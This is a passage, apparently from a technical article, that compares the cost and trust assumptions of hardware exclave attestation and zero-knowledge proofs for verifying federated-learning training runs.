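| Updating the global model | 5 s | 29 s | 2 s |
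| Coordination and communication | 1,286 s | 1,983 s | 70 s |
| Total | 10,721 s | 11,897 s | 118 s |

The whole run took 11% longer, which means just under 10% less training per second. Verifying the training adds only 27 seconds per round. Rizzini and colleagues, who use the system's earlier name, VerifiableFL, list the added time as 866 seconds, which is the full training time per round with exclaves.

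Nobody has proved the same task cryptographically, but Xia and colleagues measured slowdowns of at least 5,000 times for a fine-tuning step on a larger model. At that rate, one client would need about seven weeks to prove one round of this training. The two tasks differ in many ways, but not enough to explain so large a gap. Exclaves also run ordinary floating-point training code, so nobody has to write a circuit. For 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, an auditor can check all the signatures and build the chain in 19 seconds.

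With exclaves, the participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Exclaves as designed need changes to AMD's proprietary firmware that Guo and colleagues couldn't make, so they tested a software substitute for the security chip on existing AMD processors. The substitute runs on the main processor and shares parts such as caches with programs that an attacker may control, so its signing key is less safe.

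Their threat model also excludes advanced physical attacks, such as extracting keys from the security chip, because these require money and expertise. That assumption is reasonable for a rented cloud server but weaker when a client runs the hardware itself, since the party with a motive to cheat then has physical access to the chip. Anyone with the signing key could sign records for training that never happened, much as anyone with a Groth16 setup secret can forge proofs.

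Some problems remain with either approach. Exclaves don't detect data that a client poisoned before training, although a signed record can show that the client ran an agreed filter on it. They also don't hide updates from whoever operates the aggregator's computer. ExclaveFL adds noise for that purpose, while other systems use hardware that is designed to keep its memory secret but may leak. Somebody also has to confirm that the program behind an attested hash does the agreed training, just as somebody has to examine a circuit.

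Rizzini and colleagues add that attestations depend on services and certificates that the vendor maintains, which complicates audits many years later. An auditor who has the public parameters, the statement and a stored zero-knowledge proof can repeat the check without any company's help.
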